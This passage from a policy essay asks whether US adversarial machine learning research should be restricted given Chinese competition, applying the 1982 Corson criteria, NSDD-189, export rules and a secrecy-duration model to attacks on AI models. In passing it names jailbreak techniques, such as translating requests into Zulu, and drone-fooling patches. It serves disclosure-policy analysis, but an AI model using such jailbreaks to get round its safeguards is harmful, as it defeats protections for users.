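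No Chinese body threatened anything so drastic in 2019 or 2026. CAST and the CCF withdrew support from a particular conference or society and left researchers free to publish elsewhere. A gradual move to Chinese conferences is more likely than a complete stop, and the West would lose less from it if the papers still appeared in English. Chinese scientists also want foreign readers. According to The Wire China, the Association for Computing Machinery published 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40 percent of them had a corresponding author in China, twice the share in 2020.

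Direct collaboration is much smaller and has been shrinking. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, The Wire China reports. WIRED found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or 2.7 percent, had authors from institutions in both countries. CSET's figure of 24 percent for 2019 isn't comparable, because it is the joint papers' share of one country's most cited work, while WIRED's is their share of papers from all countries.

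Joint papers also tend to be influential, according to *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (Scientific Reports, 2024). Part of the difference in impact may be because strong groups are more likely to find foreign partners, or because a joint paper has readers in two countries from the start. If so, ending a collaboration would reduce impact by less than the difference suggests.

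Other Western countries would lose some of these ties too. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that the United States had the most AI publications with Chinese co-authors, followed by Britain and then the European Union as a whole. If the US alone imposed limits, Chinese researchers could do more of their joint work with Europeans.

Co-authorship figures also leave out Chinese scientists who work in the United States, because they classify authors by institution. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies showing that authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American output of top AI papers as authors from the United States did. A restriction that applied to foreign nationals, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did at first, could therefore cut American research teams off from some of their own members.

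## Does adversarial machine learning research meet the official tests for restriction?

Most adversarial machine learning research doesn't meet the tests that American officials and their advisers have set for restricting science. The United States is far from the only source of it, and current export rules exempt almost anything a researcher publishes. Two kinds of finding come much closer: a weakness in a particular military system, and an unrepaired weakness in a leading AI model that only its maker can examine.

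### The four criteria of 1982

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American research. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a study of whether the government should control scientific information. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, gave its advice in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel's briefers included Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest, two of the academics who had published public-key cryptography.

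The panel recommended leaving all university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and it takes little time to get from basic science to an application.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques related to a process or to production.
3. Transferring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
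4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also supply it have equally secure controls.

If "China" replaces "the Soviet Union" in the criteria, adversarial machine learning easily meets the first one, because an attack on a language model is usually a working program by the time researchers describe it.

The second test is debatable here. A pattern that hides a vehicle from a drone has a direct military use, but a general way to jailbreak chatbots has many uses and doesn't obviously involve a "process" in the panel's sense. The panel's example was integrated circuit research, where university work was merging with manufacturing methods.

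Most published attacks probably fail the third criterion. RAND's printed patches stopped hiding a Jeep once the drone was above about 100 feet, and there seems to be no public evidence that China's military has turned an academic attack into a weapon. But a working attack on a system that American forces rely on could meet the criterion.

The field as a whole fails the fourth criterion, because Chinese organisations contribute to more of its articles than American ones do. Researchers in Singapore, Germany, Britain and elsewhere also publish attacks, so the United States would need all of those countries to adopt equally strict controls.

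Research must meet every criterion to be restricted. But the panel wrote its criteria for whole technologies, and even when rival countries both have a technology, one of them can be the only source of an important finding. Applying the criteria to individual findings is therefore fairer to the case for restriction.

The panel expected a few "gray areas" to meet all four criteria without justifying classification. In those cases, it thought the government could bar citizens of certain countries from government-funded research. The government could also have 60 days to request changes to a paper, but researchers would keep the right to publish. The panel advised against using export rules for this purpose.

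The National Academies panel was cautious about restrictions because it had found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. It worried more about the know-how that visitors gained during long stays in American laboratories. It also doubted that controls could protect information for long, since the Soviets had many other ways to get it, some outside American jurisdiction. It preferred "security by accomplishment", staying ahead by doing better research, to security by secrecy.

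The panel gave that advice assuming the United States was ahead. It believed that more scientific information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back, and it still favoured openness. In adversarial machine learning, the United States may receive at least as much information as it shares, which strengthens the case for exchange. It also means the United States can't rely on a lead for its security.

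### The directive on fundamental research

President Reagan's administration adopted a similar approach in September 1985 in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as NSDD-189. The directive covers federally funded *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

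Under NSDD-189, the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the research. The agency should decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards the money, and review its grants periodically. It can't impose a milder restriction on unclassified research, such as compulsory review of papers, unless a statute allows it.

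That exception leaves Congress free to create new restrictions. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its accompanying memorandum revealed a loophole. A later president could also replace the directive without asking Congress.

NSDD-189 still seems to be in force. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2010, when a senior official called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" for control. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, still relied on the directive's definition in its November guidance. In its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, the White House describes American research as open but complains that some foreign governments exploit this openness to avoid the cost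 of doing research themselves.

The directive doesn't cover research that companies fund themselves, which includes much of the work on the most capable models, but export rules do apply to companies.

### Export rules on published research

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls, exempts two kinds of unclassified knowledge. The first is anything already available to the public without restrictions, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. The second is the results of fundamental research that university or company researchers intend to publish.

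The first exemption also covers a manuscript that an author sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers in the hope of publishing it. This rule dates from 2016, so in 2019 IEEE probably had little reason to fear that sending ordinary manuscripts to reviewers at Huawei would count as an export.

eCFR's *Published*, the government's online text of the rule, listed narrow exceptions in August 2026. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, as do certain computer files that a machine can use to make a gun. The government could try to add a similar exception for programs that attack AI models, but it would have to define them, and researchers often use the same programs to test defences. The 1982 panel also noted that the Constitution limits the government's power to restrain scientific communication.

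Withholding a finding can bring it under export control. Researchers who keep a result restricted or proprietary lose the exemption for fundamental research. They might need a licence to explain the result to a foreign colleague, depending on what it is and where the colleague comes from. A laboratory that wants to warn a few foreign defenders privately could therefore face more legal trouble than one that publishes everything.

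Compulsory government review could have the same effect. Research isn't exempt while its authors are under a binding restriction on publishing it, but becomes exempt once the restriction ends. Voluntary review need not have this effect, because the research still counts as intended for publication if its authors release it in line with the review's outcome.

### Limits on research partners

The United States has recently become stricter about whom researchers work with. According to the AAU, an association of leading universities, the defence act for 2025 barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions, and the act for 2026 extended the limits.

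In July 2026, the NSF announced that it would stop funding collaboration with organisations that the Pentagon and other agencies had flagged as security risks. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported that the agencies' lists include many Chinese companies. The NSF had previously decided case by case, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reported that the ban is due next year and still has to go through public comment.

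In August, the Pentagon went further and ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties and end "problematic" ones or risk losing funding, according to *What to Know About the Pentagon's Crackdown on Universities' Foreign Research Ties* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). Harvard and MIT were reportedly among the universities.

These measures don't stop anyone in China from reading American papers. They come closer to addressing the 1982 panel's concern about know-how. But the panel would have barred foreign participants only from work on technologies that met all four of its criteria. The new limits depend on who the partner is, so they can block harmless research too.

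### Foreign availability

Congress's 2018 export control law discourages unilateral controls but doesn't forbid them. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* says such controls are generally less effective when items are "widely available from foreign sources", and that officials should use them only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. Under the Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, officials must also consider a technology's development abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would work.

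There is a formal test of foreign availability for items already under control. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an item must:

- actually be available to the country in question
- come from a source outside the United States
- be available in sufficient quantity to make the American control ineffective
- be of comparable quality, judged by such things as function and performance

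For China, "sufficient quantity" means enough to meet its military needs. If an item passes, the commerce secretary normally lifts the control. The president can keep the control for national security reasons but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign supply. If China were the source, the president would have to negotiate with the Chinese government to restrict its own researchers.

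The test doesn't apply directly to published papers, because they aren't under export control. Officials evidently haven't kept it up to date, since the text still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO allies, as controlled countries.

Its criteria are still useful for thinking about attacks. Quantity hardly matters, because one copy of a paper can serve a whole country. General attack methods also meet the quality criterion, because Chinese groups have developed some of the strongest ones. That criterion is harder to meet for a flaw in one particular system, because a general attack may not work on that system.

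### Who gains more from publication?

None of these rules adequately accounts for the defenders who also read papers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe propose comparing how much a publication helps people who would misuse it with how much it helps people who would prevent the misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain the most are in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. China's best groups are probably too capable to be in this zone for most refinements of known attacks, but they may be in it for a completely new idea.

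AI agents are changing who benefits from published research. With an agent's help, criminals can use technical papers they couldn't use on their own, while more capable groups can find new attacks themselves and so need the papers less. Publication may therefore be becoming more useful to criminals and less useful to China.

Published code mainly helps less capable attackers, because experts can write their own, while a new insight helps highly capable attackers most. Publishing a paper without its code is therefore a better precaution against criminals than against China.

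Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that a result may as well be published because another group will soon publish it anyway. If every researcher relied on this argument, nobody would hold anything back. They advise researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is sensible advice for an individual, but a Western government can't set policy for Chinese researchers. A government considering a unilateral restriction needs to know, among the main things, how likely Chinese researchers are to publish the same result.

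How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how easily the solution can reach everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

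### Are AI models harder to repair than software?

Software makers can often write a patch within weeks that fixes a flaw completely, and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that defences against AI misuse will usually be so simple, because the misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch.

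This example involves using AI to deceive people. Adversarial machine learning is mainly about deceiving AI, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. But two of their questions still apply: is the weakness part of how the system works, and can someone install a fix centrally?

Recent results mostly support their doubt about the first. Companies have become good at blocking known attacks, such as the 2023 jailbreak search, but newer attacks of the same kind still often succeed.

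Defences can still make attacks much more expensive. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak of the best-defended models would cost $14,000 or more. That would deter many amateurs, but it is a trivial sum for a state.

The answer to the second question depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a closed model can change it once and protect every user immediately, much as a website owner can. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the locking system. A military system falls in between, because its owner controls every copy but may need a long time to retrain, test and install the model.

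Researchers also seem to put less effort into defence than attack. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 in another 15 surveys where he could calculate it. The imbalance was especially large at computer vision conferences such as CVPR, which had more than four attack papers for every defence paper.

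Zhang blames the incentives, because an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks on many models without making the models less useful. His count doesn't show how well deployed defences work, since companies keep many of their defences private. It also depends on which reviews he chose, and several were about a single type of attack.

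Both sides of the publication debate can use these findings. Publishing attacks brings less benefit than researchers tend to claim if few people turn them into defences, but it also does less harm if many of the attacks work only in favourable conditions. Zhang wants more reward for defence research and doesn't call for fewer attack papers. Restricting the whole field would also cut off defence research, and restricting only attack research would leave defenders with fewer attacks to test against.

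### Sharing safety research with rivals

Governments also have to decide whether to let researchers work on these problems with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in joint research on AI safety. Such research could make AI more capable everywhere, improve the rival's capabilities in particular, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

They assess these risks in four areas. They consider cooperation easier on methods for verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, than on shared infrastructure and model evaluation. Adversarial attacks are not one of the four areas, so the conclusions don't settle whether American and Chinese researchers should study attacks together.

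Their list of risks is still useful. Joint work on a general attack against a public model would expose little that either side wanted to hide, but joint tests of a model that one side's army uses could expose a great deal. Defences are probably easier to share than attacks. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

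A defence against jailbreaks could meet both conditions if it didn't reveal how to get around it. That is difficult, because knowing how a defence works often helps an attacker.

### How much time does secrecy buy?

Suppose that a rival finds results of a certain kind at an average rate of *r* per year, and that withheld results reach the rival by other routes at a rate of *l*. These routes include theft, careless conversation and publication by someone in a third country. If both rates are constant, the chance that the rival still doesn't know a result after *t* years is:

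*e^(−(r + l)t)*

The average time before the rival learns it is then:

*D = 1 ÷ (r + l)*

For a general method that many groups are close to finding, *r* might be 2. With no leaks, secrecy would gain six months on average. If leaks were as likely as discovery, with *l* also 2, it would gain only three. These rates are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured them for adversarial machine learning.

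Leaks shorten secrecy even more when a finding is hard to rediscover. If a rival had a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw in any one year, *r* would be about 0.22 and secrecy would last 4.5 years on average. An average of one leak every two years would cut that to about 17 months. A government that keeps an important flaw secret should therefore tell very few people about it, though this also leaves fewer people to repair it.

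The delay is worth having only if it outlasts the cost to defenders. If researchers publish immediately, the rival can use the attack until defenders have a solution. If they keep it secret, the rival starts later, but the solution may also take longer because fewer people are working on it. Let *F* be the time defenders need under secrecy. The average time for which the rival can use the attack is:

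*F − D(1 − e^(−F/D))*

When *F* is much longer than *D*, this is close to *F − D*. The table compares three invented cases.

| Time to repair if published | Time to repair if secret | Exposure if published | Exposure if secret, no leaks | Exposure if secret, with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 2 days | 5 days |
| 12 months | 15 months | 12 months | 9.5 months | 12 months |
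| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 18 months | 21 months |

Secrecy works very well in the first case, where a company can repair its own model without outside help. In the second, secrecy slows the repair by three months, so it helps if nothing leaks but makes no difference if leaks halve the delay. In the third, defenders need ideas from many other researchers, so secrecy leaves people exposed for longer.

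If nobody can ever repair the weakness, secrecy only delays the rival's access to the attack by six months, or three with leaks. That delay could matter a lot during a war but hardly at all otherwise. The calculation also leaves out two harms of secrecy. People who don't know about a weakness can't stop using the system, and a restriction may discourage harmless research that would have led to better defences. Nor does the calculation include the benefit of keeping the attack from criminals and poorer states, which may take longer than China to find it.

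### Restriction, openness and delay

People who favour restriction can point out that a government can release a secret later but can't take back a published paper. They can also argue that flaws in AI models often can't be completely fixed, and that AI agents are making it easier to turn papers into working attacks. Few of them want to restrict a whole field. Paul Scharre's proposal to suppress findings that are hard to discover but easy to reproduce would cover only the rare cases in which *r* is low and a rival could use the result quickly.

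The opposite view was prominent in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse them to produce fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding part of the work was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that the dangers were a reason to make such models available, so that researchers could guard against misuse. The students' success is good evidence that capable outsiders can repeat a known result, but weaker evidence about whether they would have had the original idea.

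Delayed disclosure, which OpenAI called "staged release", is a compromise with a long history in computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that OpenAI delayed for several months when about one month was common for software flaws. Even some defenders of openness delayed release. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it, first gave its largest version only to researchers who asked, and released it to everyone several months later.

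Delay also has a legal advantage over permanent secrecy, because researchers who still intend to publish, and are free to do so, probably keep their exemption from export rules. Delay works best with a deadline, since a company could otherwise postpone publication indefinitely to avoid embarrassment. The 1982 panel's 60-day limit for reviewing papers is a reasonable model, though a weakness in a military system may take much longer to repair.

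### Verdicts for five kinds of finding

The table applies the tests to individual findings. Here, a *working jailbreak* is one an ordinary user could discover by experimenting, and an *unpatched flaw* is one someone found with inside access to the model. The delays are rough judgements based on how easily others could make the same finding.

| Finding | 1982 criteria | Comparable knowledge in China? | Who gains more from immediate publication? | Likely delay from secrecy | Verdict |
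|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General attack algorithm | Fails | Usually | Usually defenders | Months | Publish |
| Result on an open-weight model | Fails | Yes, or easy to get | Unclear | Months or less | Publish after warning developers |
| Working jailbreak of a commercial model | Usually fails | Often | Attackers, until the company blocks it | Weeks or months | Delay briefly |
| Unpatched flaw in a frontier model | May pass | Probably not | Attackers | Possibly years | Withhold until repaired or a deadline passes |
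| Flaw in a named military system | Probably passes | Probably not | Attackers | Possibly years | Classify |

**General algorithms** fail the tests mainly because the United States isn't the only source of them. The difficult exception is a new idea that leads to a whole class of attacks, as the gradient-sign method did. Chinese researchers might not find such an idea on their own for some time, but defenders would also need many researchers to study it, as in the third case of the delay calculation. The people who have the idea may also not recognise how important it is before they publish.

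Anyone in China can download open-weight models and repeat an attack experiment on them. Publishing the attack can't protect copies already in use, but it can help people decide whether to use a model and help developers train the next version. A short warning period before publication does little harm and gives companies time to check whether the attack also works on their closed models.

The company behind a commercial model can usually block a particular jailbreak quickly, so delaying publication by a few weeks removes most of the immediate danger. Researchers can then publish the general method and leave out the exact inputs. Leaving out the inputs protects less if the method is simple enough for a reader to recreate them, as with the 2023 jailbreak that involved translating a request into Zulu.

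A company that finds a flaw in its own frontier model can already keep it secret, so no new law is needed. If other companies' models might have the same flaw, it should warn them privately, although export rules could complicate warnings to foreign firms. If the flaw can't be repaired, keeping it secret until a repair exists could mean keeping it secret forever, while customers rely on a model they wrongly think is safe. A disclosure deadline would at least require the company to tell customers about the risk, even if it still withheld the attack method.

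**Military systems.** This is the only one of the five that probably meets all four of the 1982 criteria, and the government can already classify research that it funds. Classification protects less if the army built its system on a public model, because a Chinese team could download the same model and look for attacks that transfer to the army's system. An independent academic might also find the flaw without government money or access. NSDD-189 wouldn't apply to that research, and the government might have to rely on the academic's agreement to delay publication. American cryptographers accepted voluntary review by the NSA in the 1980s, but the 1982 panel doubted that the arrangement would suit most other fields.
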